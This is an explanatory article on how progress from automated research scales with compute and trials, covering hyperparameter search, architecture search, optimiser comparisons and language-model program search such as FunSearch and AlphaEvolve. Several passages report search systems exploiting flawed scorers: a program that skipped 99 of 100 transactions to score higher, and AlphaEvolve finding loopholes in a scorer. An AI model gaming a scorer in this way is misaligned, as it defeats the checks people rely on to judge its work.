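# Returns to Automated Research: Evidence from Chemistry, Materials, Chip Design and Machine Learning

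## What a return to automated research is and how it is measured

Automated research is the use of machines both to suggest candidate solutions to a scientific or engineering problem and to test them, with little or no human choice between trials. A candidate may be a setting for a neural network, a computer program, a chip layout, a drug molecule or a recipe for a crystal, and a test may take a second on a laptop or a day in a laboratory. The return to automated research is the progress made with each additional unit of input, which may be computing power, money, experiments or time. Returns diminish when each additional unit adds less progress than the one before. How fast they diminish depends on the field and on what the researcher chooses to count, so one person can correctly report steady returns and another diminishing returns from the same system.

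### The loop of proposing and scoring

Automated research systems in very different fields run the same loop. A proposer suggests a candidate, a scorer tests it and returns a number or a verdict, and the system records the result. The simplest proposers, such as random sampling, ignore the record. Others learn from it. A statistical model refits to the scores so far and picks the most promising candidate, while a language model reads earlier attempts and writes a new one. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for language models. A search algorithm selects past candidates for the model to read, the model writes a new candidate based on them, an evaluator program scores it, and an archive stores the result. The goal is a high score within a fixed number of evaluations. In most such systems the designers set the selection rule before the run,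 but in AgentDiscover the model chooses which past attempts to read.

The loop's return is measured in the scorer's units, so a flawed scorer can turn extra search into extra error. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three program-search methods forty times each on a scheduling task whose scorer did not check that a schedule included all 100 transactions. Two of the forty runs of one method found a program that scheduled a single transaction, skipped the other 99 and scored about four times higher than any earlier result. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes the general problem. When a system draws many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the outcome depends on whether the top score among the right answers is higher than the top score among the wrong ones. Both rise with the number of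 draws. If the wrong answers' scores have the longer upper tail, further draws eventually make the final choice worse even as its score improves.

*Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (2026) found that making the scorer stricter did not by itself yield better discoveries. It compared three scorers, ranging from minimal screening to a full set of constraints plus a worst-case stress test, and tested each scorer's winner once on problem instances outside the search.

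### One search, a better proposer, a whole field

People use the word "return" for three different relations, and evidence about one of them settles little about the others.

The narrowest sense concerns a single search. If f(x₁), f(x₂) and so on are the scores of successive candidates, the best result after t trials is

M(t) = max { f(x₁), …, f(xₜ) }

and the plot of M against t is the best-so-far curve. It never falls. It stays level for a while, jumps when a candidate beats all earlier ones, then levels off again. Its slope, averaged over many runs, is the return to more searching with the same proposer, the same scorer and the same problem.

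A better proposer raises the whole curve of score against running time. *AIRA_2* (2026) tested a system of AI agents on 30 past machine-learning competitions and scored it by percentile rank, roughly the share of human entries that it would have beaten. With Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro as the proposer, the average was 59.9 after 3 hours, 71.8 after 24 and 76.0 after 72. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same system, it was 71.7, 81.5 and 83.1. The newer model reached in 3 hours what the older one reached in 24, so at that level changing the model had about the same effect as running the system eight times longer, though standard errors of more than three points make this figure rough. Both curves flatten, so a laboratory that kept the same model would see diminishing returns, while one that changed its model at every release might see steady gains. *From Search to Research* (2026), on the automated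 search for signals that predict financial returns, studies the two effects together by varying the depth of research within a run and examining how the gain from depth depends on the model.

Designers can also keep the same model and change the rule that decides which past candidates it builds on. The evidence for this is more mixed. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) compared such rules at matched budgets and found that none was consistently best. Oved and colleagues found that the ranking can reverse with the budget. On a task of planning data broadcasts, the method that ranked last of three with one run ranked first with forty. Farahbakhsh and colleagues, however, report better scores at lower cost when the model plans its own search. A comparison at one budget can therefore be misleading about which method is best. The same caution applies to the acceleration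 factors (savings in experiments) and enhancement factors (gains in results) that robotic laboratories report.

For a whole field, the input is everyone's total effort and the output is the state of the art, which includes the proposers that later searches will use. A loop's curves can therefore flatten while the field speeds up. The reverse can also happen, because much research takes place outside the loop. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide research into stages and describe strong gains in some, such as design with the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, and subtler gains in others, such as choosing questions.

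Fields also tend to make their easy discoveries first, so each later one takes more effort. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues measured this effect, and the returns parameter r reflects it in AI software by relating progress to research input.

### Counting successes and keeping the best

The simplest proposer picks candidates at random. If their scores follow a normal distribution and a researcher counts every candidate more than two standard deviations above the average as a success, the hit rate is about 2.3%. On average, 100 trials give about 2 successes and 10,000 trials give about 228. The expected number of successes grows in proportion to the number of trials, so each additional trial adds the same number on average.

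A researcher who needs only the single best candidate gets a very different answer from the same data. Let p(x) be the chance that one random candidate scores above x. The chance that all n candidates fall below x is (1 − p(x))ⁿ. This is close to zero when p(x) is much larger than 1/n and close to one when p(x) is much smaller, so the best of n candidates usually lies near the score that one candidate in n exceeds. For a normal distribution, with x in standard deviations above the average, p(x) shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/2). Setting this equal to 1/n and solving for x gives

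expected best of n ≈ √(2 ln n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Sabhapandit (2019), in *Extremes and Records*, derives the formula along with its corrections, which are large at ordinary sample sizes. For 10 draws the formula gives 2.15 standard deviations and for 100 draws 3.03, while the exact averages in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* are 1.54 and 2.51. The exact averages for 1,000 and 10,000 draws are about 3.24 and 3.85.

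Each tenfold increase in trials thus adds a little less than the one before, first 0.97 standard deviations, then 0.73, then 0.61. The gain per trial falls far more steeply. Each of the 9,000 trials that take a search from 1,000 to 10,000 adds, on average, about a twelfth as much as each of the 900 trials that took it from 100 to 1,000. Ten billion trials would bring the best result to only about 6.4 standard deviations.

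Some researchers care only about whether the search succeeds at all, not how many successes it produces or how good the best one is. With a hit rate of 2.3%, the chance of at least one success is 21% after 10 trials, 90% after 100 and nearly 100% after 1,000. A company that needs only one working molecule therefore gets nearly all the value from the early trials.

The hit rate is constant only when candidates are picked at random. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models a researcher who ranks all candidates by their predicted chance of success and tests them from the top. The hit rate then falls with every step down the list, and the researcher stops when the expected value of a test no longer covers its cost. A better predictor raises the hit rate at the top of the list and lowers it further down, so successes come sooner but their count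 also flattens sooner. The hit rate among the first 50 candidates on a ranked list is therefore a poor guide to what the next 5,000 would yield.

### The shape of the upper tail

The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly, and this rate is specific to the normal distribution. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) shows that for every continuous distribution, the chance that the next random draw beats the best of K earlier draws is about 1/K. Blind search in any field therefore produces, on average, about 5 new records in its first 100 trials, 7 or 8 in its first 1,000 and 10 in its first 10,000. The size of each improvement differs between fields.

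In a heavy-tailed distribution, very high scores are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x falls as x^(−α) and the best of n draws grows as n^(1/α). With α = 2, a hundredfold increase in trials multiplies the best result by ten. With α below 1, the best result grows faster than the number of trials (*On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution*, 2025), so even blind sampling has increasing returns.

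In a bounded distribution, scores cannot exceed a ceiling. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of n draws averages n/(n + 1), so the gap to the ceiling shrinks roughly as 1/n. The gap closes more slowly if candidates become scarcer near the ceiling. Sabhapandit gives the general rate as n^(−1/β), where β is larger when candidates near the ceiling are scarcer.

| Random trials | Successes beyond 2 standard deviations, normal | Average best, normal (standard deviations) | Average best, bounded (ceiling at 1) | Average best, heavy-tailed (α = 2) |
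|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.54 | 0.909 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 2.51 | 0.990 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 3.24 | 0.999 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 228 | 3.85 | 0.9999 | 177 |

The same results can show different returns depending on the scale of measurement. Chemists often quote a drug's potency as a logarithm. If that logarithm has an exponential tail, which thins by a constant factor with each further step, the best value among n tested molecules grows in proportion to ln n. Potency on the ordinary scale then has a Pareto tail, and its best value grows as a power of n.

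These formulas assume that draws are independent. A proposer that learns from its results breaks this assumption, and Sabhapandit notes that no general theory covers the maximum of strongly correlated quantities. For real systems, the formulas are best read as a baseline estimate of what blind sampling would have achieved. *AIRA_2* includes a baseline of this kind, with eight agents that started each attempt afresh and shared nothing. Their average percentile was 54.7 after 3 hours, 64.0 after 24 and 65.2 after 72. Eight agents that built on one another's results kept improving after the independent agents had nearly levelled off, and reached 76.0 by 72 hours.

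### The unit of input

The curve for a given search also depends on how its inputs are measured. In *AIRA_2*, the system scored 41.3 after three hours with one graphics processor (GPU) and 59.9 after three hours with eight, so the extra hardware added nearly 19 points in the same running time. But eight GPUs use 24 GPU-hours in three hours, and a single GPU running for 24 hours scored 56.8. With GPU-hours held equal, the advantage of eight GPUs was only 3 points, which is within measurement error, although it widened to 7.5 points at 144 GPU-hours.

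Agrawal and colleagues give another reason why saving time in a laboratory may not save money. Tests run in parallel finish sooner, but researchers pay for some that they could have skipped by testing one at a time and stopping at the first success.

Counting trials ignores differences in their cost. Farahbakhsh and colleagues observe that a language model re-reads its whole context at every call, so later steps in a long session cost more than earlier ones. A curve that climbs steadily when plotted against trials can therefore flatten when plotted against dollars. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) accounts for this by recording the best score so far at fixed levels of spending instead of counting iterations.

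Computing power is not a uniform input either, because its effect depends on which experiments it is used for. In machine-learning research, according to *MLS-Bench* (2026), small trial runs cannot by themselves establish that a method works at scale, and the tests that can need much more compute. When the benchmark gave five agents a compute budget to use as they chose, GPT-5.4 used little of it and was the only one to improve its result, while Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot on the wrong experiments and did worse. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) treats the input as a list of separate resources, including deliberation, execution, repair, review and human help. It recommends that a study of returns fix its budget levels in advance and hold the tasks, model family, tools, data and evaluation method constant. Measuring progress by calendar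 time meets almost none of these conditions, because over a year a field acquires new models, new tools and larger budgets. A plot of progress against the date therefore mixes the slope of each search with the arrival of better proposers and the growth of total effort.

### Gains near a limit

Percentage gains are misleading when results are close to their maximum. In the bounded column of the table, going from 10 to 100 trials raises the best result by 9% and going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by less than 1%, yet each step removes about nine-tenths of the remaining gap to the maximum. Similarly, raising a power converter's efficiency from 50% to 51% cuts its losses by 2%, while raising it from 98% to 99% cuts them by half.

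In experiments by Oved and colleagues, running one method forty times instead of once raised its expected best score by 53% on broadcast planning and by 0.8% on packing circles into a square. Geometry sets a maximum score for the packing task, so the two percentages don't show how much better search worked on one task than the other. Percentile ranks have the same defect, since they stop at 100 and, as *AIRA_2* notes, each further point requires overtaking stronger competitors. Part of the flattening in its curves may come from the scale. Where the limit is known, the share of the remaining gap that a search closes is a fairer measure than the percentage gain. The limit is unknown for most problems in chemistry or machine learning, and percentage gains are then reliable only for comparing methods that start from the same point on the same problem.

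## Tuning and designing neural networks by search

Machine-learning researchers automate part of their work by having a program choose how to build or train a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights, often millions or billions of numbers, until its output fits the data. Hyperparameters are settings fixed before training starts. They include the number of layers, the number of examples in each training step (the batch size) and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. The scorer for each trial is a training run followed by a test on validation data (examples kept out of training). A trial takes seconds on a small table of data and weeks on a large language model, so its length largely determines how many trials a search can run.

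### Grid search and random search

Grid search tries every combination of a few values of each hyperparameter, and the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tuned 14 hyperparameters of a small language model, 13 of them numerical. Five values for each of the 13 would give about 1.2 billion combinations. Trying them all on one processor, at the study's five minutes per trial, would take about 11,600 years.

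Random search draws the values for each trial independently from ranges that the researcher chooses. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, found that it matched or beat grid search in a small fraction of the computing time. Their explanation is that most hyperparameters hardly matter. If a researcher tunes two hyperparameters and only the learning rate makes a difference, a three-by-three grid tests just three learning rates in nine trials, while random search tests nine. Bergstra and Bengio also proposed random search as the baseline for judging cleverer methods, and it is still used that way.

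A common rule of thumb is that 60 random trials are enough to find a good hyperparameter setting. If 5% of the settings in the chosen ranges count as good, all 60 trials miss them with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The chance of finding at least one is therefore about 95%, however many hyperparameters there are. Another 60 trials raise that chance only to 99.8%, but they roughly halve the expected rank of the best setting, from the top 1.6% to the top 0.8%, because the best of n random settings lies on average in the top 1/(n + 1). Each further halving requires twice as many trials.

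A setting's high rank does not guarantee a good result. In the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, 56% of random trials ran out of memory, so the best 5% of all settings were only the best 11% of those that worked. Random search made 568 trials per run on average, enough to expect a setting in the top 0.2%. It lowered the model's error in predicting text, measured in bits per byte, from about 0.991 to 0.987. A proposer that learned from its results reached 0.977 with about the same number of completed training runs, so the best random setting gave only about a quarter of the proposer's improvement.

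Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, wanted researchers to publish this relation between tuning and results. They argued that a final test score cannot by itself establish which of two models is better, and proposed plotting the expected validation score of the best model against the number of trials or the training time. The calculation needs only the scores of N random trials, sorted from v₁ (lowest) to v_N (highest). The estimated best of n trials is

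Σ vᵢ · [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ]

where the bracket is the chance that vᵢ is the highest of n scores drawn from the list. Applied to several published results, the method gave computing times from hours to weeks for reaching a given accuracy.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is biased downward. The formula draws scores with replacement, so the same trial can come up twice. If fifty trials were run, fifty draws miss the best one 36% of the time. The error is largest at the right-hand end of the curve, where it makes returns seem to diminish faster than they do. Tang and colleagues derived an unbiased alternative.

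### Bayesian optimisation and early stopping

Bayesian optimisation uses the record that random search ignores. It begins with a few random trials and fits a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the score of any untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is. For each candidate x it then calculates the expected improvement,

EI(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − M)]

where f(x) is the uncertain score and M is the best score so far. This value is high for settings with a good predicted score and also for settings about which the surrogate knows little. The program tests the candidate with the highest value, adds the result to the record, refits the surrogate and repeats. As M rises, the expected improvement usually falls, so the method produces its own forecast of diminishing returns.

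Two surrogates are common. A Gaussian process predicts similar scores for similar settings. A tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) models good settings separately from the rest, and proposes settings that are common among the good ones and rare among the rest. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues, 2011) tested methods based on expected improvement on deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network for which random search was unreliable. The methods found significantly better settings than any reported before.

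Early stopping reduces the computation each trial needs. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) builds on a procedure called successive halving, which in practice often keeps the best third of the settings after each round. Suppose a full training run lasts 81 passes through the data. The program trains 81 random settings for one pass each, then the best 27 for three passes, the best 9 for nine, the best 3 for 27 and the winner for all 81. Even if every round restarts from scratch, the total is 405 passes, against 6,561 for training all 81 settings in full. The procedure may drop a setting that learns slowly at first but would do well later, so Hyperband repeats it with fewer settings and longer first rounds. On some problems, Li and colleagues measured speed-ups of more than ten times over popular Bayesian methods.

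*Hyperparameter optimization in deep multi-target prediction* (2022) describes a version of Hyperband that combines the two ideas. Once a surrogate has enough data, it chooses the starting settings, which are otherwise chosen at random. Early stopping lets a search try more settings with the same amount of computation, but the gain from each additional setting still shrinks.

### Language models as tuners

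A language model has knowledge that a surrogate lacks, such as which learning rates usually suit which networks. Studies from 2026 differ on how much that knowledge helps.

Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, tuned classifiers on eight small datasets, five times each. Their language model, Claude Haiku, read a description of the data and the results so far and proposed one new configuration at a time. These are the average best-so-far accuracies in percent, measured by cross-validation, which trains and tests on different parts of the training data:

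| Proposer | 1 trial | 3 trials | 5 trials | 12 trials | 40 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 83.7 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| TPE | 86.7 | 87.7 | 88.7 | 89.5 | 90.1 |
| Gaussian process | 86.3 | 88.0 | 88.3 | 89.3 | 89.9 |
| Language model | 88.7 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.1 | – |

Random search gained 1.7 points per trial between the first and third trials and about 0.03 per trial between the twelfth and fortieth. The language model's first score is far higher than random search's because it comes from a default configuration that the program scored before consulting the model. The model's own proposals added 0.40 points over the next eleven trials. When random search started from the same default, it caught up with the model within five trials and led by 0.37 points after twelve.

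Most of these gains also disappeared on test data that no search had used. On seven of the eight datasets, Rodrigues and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the default, the language model and the classical methods. On the eighth, a vehicle classification task, the default scored 73.5% and forty random trials reached 82.4%. Successive halving reached 79.3% with the compute of about six full trials, which is roughly two-thirds of random search's gain for 15% of its compute. The language model kept proposing configurations close to its starting point and ended at 73.3%.

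Ferreira and colleagues gave nine methods 24 hours of GPU training time each, repeated three times. Their test problem came from autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a language model edits the training code of a small language model. They also tested the same models with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest available at the time, in two of the roles. Lower scores are better:

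| Proposer | Best bits per byte | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B choosing the 14 hyperparameters | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B rewriting the training code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 rewriting the training code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |

CMA-ES draws candidate settings from a bell-shaped distribution, which it shifts and reshapes after each batch of results. In the hybrid on the last line, the language model is given the distribution's position and shape and may replace the proposal on 30% of trials. Giving the language model more control could make results worse. When Qwen3.5-27B was used for 80% of trials, the hybrid scored 0.9902, much worse than CMA-ES alone.

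The difference between TPE and having Opus rewrite code is much smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the two effectively tied. The GPU budget excluded the time the language models took to produce proposals. No method improved meaningfully after about 300 trials, but replacing Qwen with Opus improved results in both roles, so the ranking may change again with newer models.

Language models look most useful when only a few trials can be run. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), a language-model tuner reached 0.9780 bits per byte on its tenth trial. TPE's best result in thirty trials was 0.9808, on its twenty-second. Both searches started from the same configuration, so a favourable default cannot explain the language model's lead. However, the comparison covers only one training problem, and thirty trials suit TPE poorly because its standard software, as Rodrigues and colleagues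 point out, makes the first ten at random by default.

### Neural architecture search

Neural architecture search applies the same loop to a network's structure: the operations it performs and the connections between them. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained a proposer network to write descriptions of image classifiers. A program built and trained each classifier, and the classifier's accuracy was the proposer's reward. The search ran on 800 GPUs and trained 12,800 networks. The best one misclassified 3.65% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories.

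Scoring the candidate networks took almost all of the computing time. *Meta-Learning of NAS for Few-shot Learning in Medical Image Applications* (2022) reports that searches that train every candidate in full take thousands of GPU-days. Evolutionary searches, which make small changes to the best networks found so far, can save much of this time by letting each new network inherit its parent's trained weights. This approach, known as network morphism, takes around 100 GPU-days, according to the same review. Weight sharing reduces the time further by training one large network that contains every candidate as a part, then scoring each candidate with the large network's weights.

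ENAS, a weight-sharing method that Hieu Pham and colleagues published in 2018, needed less than one day on one GPU. Its best network had an error of 2.89%, compared with the earlier 3.65%, but most of the improvement came from cutout, a training technique that blanks out a random square in each image. Without cutout, the ENAS error was 3.54%. The main advance in these two years was therefore that the search needed thousands of times less computation, since the network it found was only slightly better.

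Random search then proved nearly as good. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) tested it on CIFAR-10 and a standard language-modelling task. Random search with early stopping did at least as well as ENAS on both. Random search with weight sharing did better still and set a new record on the language task. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested eight search methods on five datasets, comparing each method with networks drawn at random from its own search space. Many struggled to beat the average random network.

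The reason is that people had already made most of the important choices. By then, researchers usually fixed the overall layout by hand and let the program search only for a small module that the network repeats many times. Nearly every network in such a space is good. DARTS, another weight-sharing method from 2018, reached an error of 2.76%, while its designers' random search in the same space reached 3.29%. DARTS's search algorithm accounted for about half a percentage point, slightly less than ENAS gained from cutout alone. Yang and colleagues likewise found that training techniques and the hand-designed layout mattered more than the details that the search selected. The search algorithm therefore deserves a small share of the credit, though these results do not establish exactly how much.

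### ASI-Arch and the straight line

A language model that writes code can propose structures outside a predefined set. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that uses this approach to design variants of linear attention. Linear attention is a mechanism for relating the words of a text that requires computation proportional to the text's length, whereas the computation for ordinary attention grows with the square of the length. The number of "state-of-the-art" architectures that ASI-Arch found rises in a nearly straight line with computing hours, which the paper calls "the first empirical scaling law for scientific discovery itself".

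The search had two main stages. ASI-Arch first trained 1,773 architectures at a size of about 20 million parameters (weights), which took about 10,000 GPU-hours. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet, a human-designed network, on both training loss and benchmark questions. Liu and colleagues removed designs that were too large or complex and retrained about 400 at 340 million parameters, which took another 10,000 GPU-hours. They counted 106 as successes and list all of them with better results than Gated DeltaNet, a stronger human design. The search therefore used about 190 GPU-hours per success.

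A constant success rate would produce the straight line, and even random guessing has a constant success rate when the threshold is fixed. Here the rate was about 27% in the second stage and 6% over the whole search. If the proposer had got steadily better at clearing the threshold, the line would have curved upwards. The threshold did not rise as better architectures were found. If an architecture had counted only when it beat all earlier ones, 400 independent draws would have yielded six or seven successes.

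Liu and colleagues also report that the average loss and benchmark score of the 50 best candidates kept improving. These averages would improve under blind sampling too, because the 50 best of 1,773 candidates would be better than the 50 best of the first 200. Liu and colleagues did not test the system's parts separately, so the data do not show how much ASI-Arch learned from its own experiments.

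Some architectures probably passed the first stage by luck. The small models answered 500 questions from each of seven benchmarks, so their average scores have a sampling error of about 0.8 percentage points. Many of the 106 architectures beat Gated DeltaNet by less than that at the small size. Retraining at a larger size gave stronger evidence, and the advantage in benchmark scores was usually between 1 and 2 points.

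The advantage in training loss shrank as the models grew. An architecture named FusionFeedback-MixNormNet beat Gated DeltaNet by 0.261 at 20 million parameters but by only 0.032 at 340 million. HybridGateFlow's advantage fell less, from 0.203 to 0.077, so it was the better of the two at the larger size. For a final test, Liu and colleagues trained five of the best designs on fifteen times more text. These averaged between 48.2% and 48.5% on benchmarks, against 46.5% for DeltaNet, 47.3% for Gated DeltaNet and 47.8% for Mamba2, all designed by humans. The improvements are real but modest, and the paper does not compare running speed, the main reason for using linear attention.

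### Whether improvements survive at larger scale

Searches test candidates on small models because training large ones takes too much compute, so the value of a discovery depends on whether it still works on large models. The best-documented cases are optimisers, the rules that turn training errors into changes to a network's weights. The usual choice for language models is AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight. Lion, which an automated search over short programs discovered in 2023, saves memory by keeping only one average, and it uses only the sign of each update. Its discoverers reported that it outperformed Adam, AdamW's predecessor, on a wide range of tasks.

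*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) retested Lion and nine other alternatives to AdamW on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Lion was at most about 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster, but its disadvantage grew with model size. Lion still uses less memory than AdamW, but the retest did not reproduce its reported performance advantage.

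Human-designed optimisers lost much of their advantage as well. Their inventors had often claimed that they trained models twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues showed that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could double the training speed of a model with 100 million parameters, so a new optimiser could seem twice as fast merely because nobody had tuned AdamW. Copying AdamW's settings to its rivals is also unfair, since Lion worked best with a weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1.

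To compare the optimisers fairly, the researchers tuned each one separately. They varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that clearly helped, and repeated this until nothing did. They then measured how much training text AdamW would need to match each rival's loss, and it was never more than 1.4 times what the rival had used. For Muon and Soap, two of the best, that ratio fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. Muon's average benchmark score at that size was 67.0%, against 67.2% for AdamW, and an extrapolation to 7 billion parameters put Muon slightly behind AdamW. The loss curves of different optimisers sometimes crossed late in training, so a search that stopped runs halfway to compare them could have chosen the wrong one.

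Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute the decline. They found that Muon, Soap and a third optimiser, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used a theoretical rule to adjust the learning rate for model size and reduced weight decay in proportion to the network's width. The advantage quickly vanished when these adjustments were wrong.

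Small tuning errors can have such large effects because loss falls very slowly with compute. If loss L is proportional to C^(−α), where C is training compute, then a small change in loss corresponds to a change in compute of

dC/C = −(1/α) · dL/L

Qiu and colleagues cite estimates of α as low as 0.05. At that value, a 2% difference in loss is equivalent to a 40% difference in compute, which is as large as the advantage in dispute.

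The disagreement may be due to how each group set the hyperparameters of its largest models. Wen and colleagues extrapolated theirs from smaller models and checked the result with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW. For Muon, they treated the learning rate as the only setting that needed to change with scale, whereas Qiu and colleagues also changed weight decay. This difference favours the higher estimate, though neither group trained a model larger than 1.4 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues note that Muon has since been used successfully to train models with a trillion parameters, but this doesn't show how much compute it saves at that size. Measuring the saving would require a well-tuned AdamW run of the same size, which is too expensive to do just for a comparison.

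## Programs improved by language models against an automatic scorer

Every trial in network tuning requires a training run. Solutions to many problems in mathematics and software are much faster to test, because a computer can count the points in a set or time a piece of code within seconds. Google DeepMind built two systems for such problems, FunSearch (published in 2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025). In both, a language model proposes candidate programs by rewriting earlier ones.

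### How the loop works and what it costs

Both systems run the usual loop of selecting, rewriting, scoring and archiving. The user supplies the scorer and a starting program, which can be very crude, and the system favours high-scoring programs when choosing which to rewrite. Both systems divide the archive into "islands" that develop separately, because always building on the current best program would soon fill the archive with near-copies. FunSearch periodically empties the lowest-scoring islands and restarts them with programs from higher-scoring islands.

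FunSearch rewrites a single function of 10 to 20 lines and draws millions of samples from a small model. AlphaEvolve edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples from stronger models (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that generating and scoring two million programs with FunSearch cost $800 to $1,400 on Google's cloud, or about a twentieth of a cent per program.

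Scoring programs can take much more compute than running the model that writes them. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 compute-hours per candidate feasible, but at that rate testing a thousand candidates takes 100,000 compute-hours. AlphaEvolve therefore tests each program on small or easy cases first and continues testing only the programs that do well.

When scoring takes little compute, a search can use fewer calls to the language model. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. When they wanted a single good construction, they had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for constructions, instead of writing the constructions directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, so one slow call to the language model could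 start a search through millions of constructions.

The scorer must also be exact, because the loop exploits its errors. When a scorer checked a condition such as positivity only at sample points, AlphaEvolve sometimes found loopholes instead of solutions. Random error can also lead to a poor choice of program. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) examined automated searches for scaffolds, which are programs that direct several calls to a language model and combine the answers. The scores were so noisy that every search chose a scaffold worse than a simple majority vote.

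### Success rates and ablations

One of FunSearch's main results is a record cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three points on a line. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set of this size. At that rate, a researcher needs 24 runs for an even chance of at least one success and about 104 for a 95% chance. Other problems were much easier. On a task of packing items into containers as they arrive, all ten runs beat the two standard rules. The runs averaged 0.44% excess containers, compared with 3.9% for the better rule.

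Romera-Paredes and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing parts of the system one at a time. They tested it on building an admissible set, a structure from which mathematicians construct large cap sets. The full system found the complete set of 3,003 elements in two of five runs. When the model always saw the same initial prompt instead of programs from the archive, no run succeeded. Five runs are too few to compare success rates, but the average set was also smaller without the archive programs.

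Replacing the language model with random edits worsened the results more. Every run levelled off at 2,763 elements or fewer, even after more than 50 million programs, about 25 times as many as finding a complete set had required. StarCoder, a weaker language model, never found the complete set either, but its sets still improved on the previous bound for cap sets.

Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and found a better one on about 20%. The 20% is a share of all the problems, including many whose best known construction is probably already optimal. In ablations, removing any one of the archive, the background information in the prompt or the stronger model made results significantly worse. The ablation curves plot score against the fraction of the compute budget, so they show which versions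 scored higher at each stage but not how much the score rose per hour of computing.

Georgiev and colleagues tested whether more trials could make up for a weaker language model. They compared a cheap model with one that cost about 15 times as much for text read and 30 times as much for text written. On a simple problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still cost roughly a tenth as much in total, and it beat the best published result for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never reached the most elaborate constructions, even with extra trials.

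AlphaEvolve passed the published record much sooner when it ran parallel searches on 20 processor threads instead of 2, but it made more model calls in total. Expert advice improved results with less added computation. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve failed to reach the best known size for a type of set until the prompt mentioned that this size was possible. Its results then improved immediately, and it eventually reached that size.

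### Score against samples

ShinkaEvolve, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, needs far fewer samples than earlier systems. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, used it to pack 26 circles into a square to maximise the sum of their radii. It beat AlphaEvolve's published result within 150 programs, where earlier systems typically needed thousands. The best score rose quickly, then in small steps, and finally levelled off. A version that always edited the best program started well but levelled off early, while one that also favoured programs with few descendants kept improving.

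AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum from 2.6340 to 2.635862, and ShinkaEvolve then raised it by only 0.005%, to 2.635982. Three later results from other systems all reached 2.635983. These sums are probably at or very near the maximum, so the task can still be used to compare how fast systems get there, but no longer to compare the quality of their answers.

TTT-Discover, a system that Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, changes the proposer during the search. In each of 50 steps, the language model writes 512 programs, and the system then uses their scores to train the model's weights. Ordinary training would raise the average score, but a search needs only one excellent program. TTT-Discover instead maximises

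J = log E[e^(βR)]

where R is a program's score and E is the average over the programs that the model writes. When β is small, this works much like the ordinary average. When β is large, the highest scores dominate, so one exceptional program influences the training more than many good ones. A full search of 25,600 programs costs about $500, or 2 cents per program, which is 30 to 50 times FunSearch's figure.

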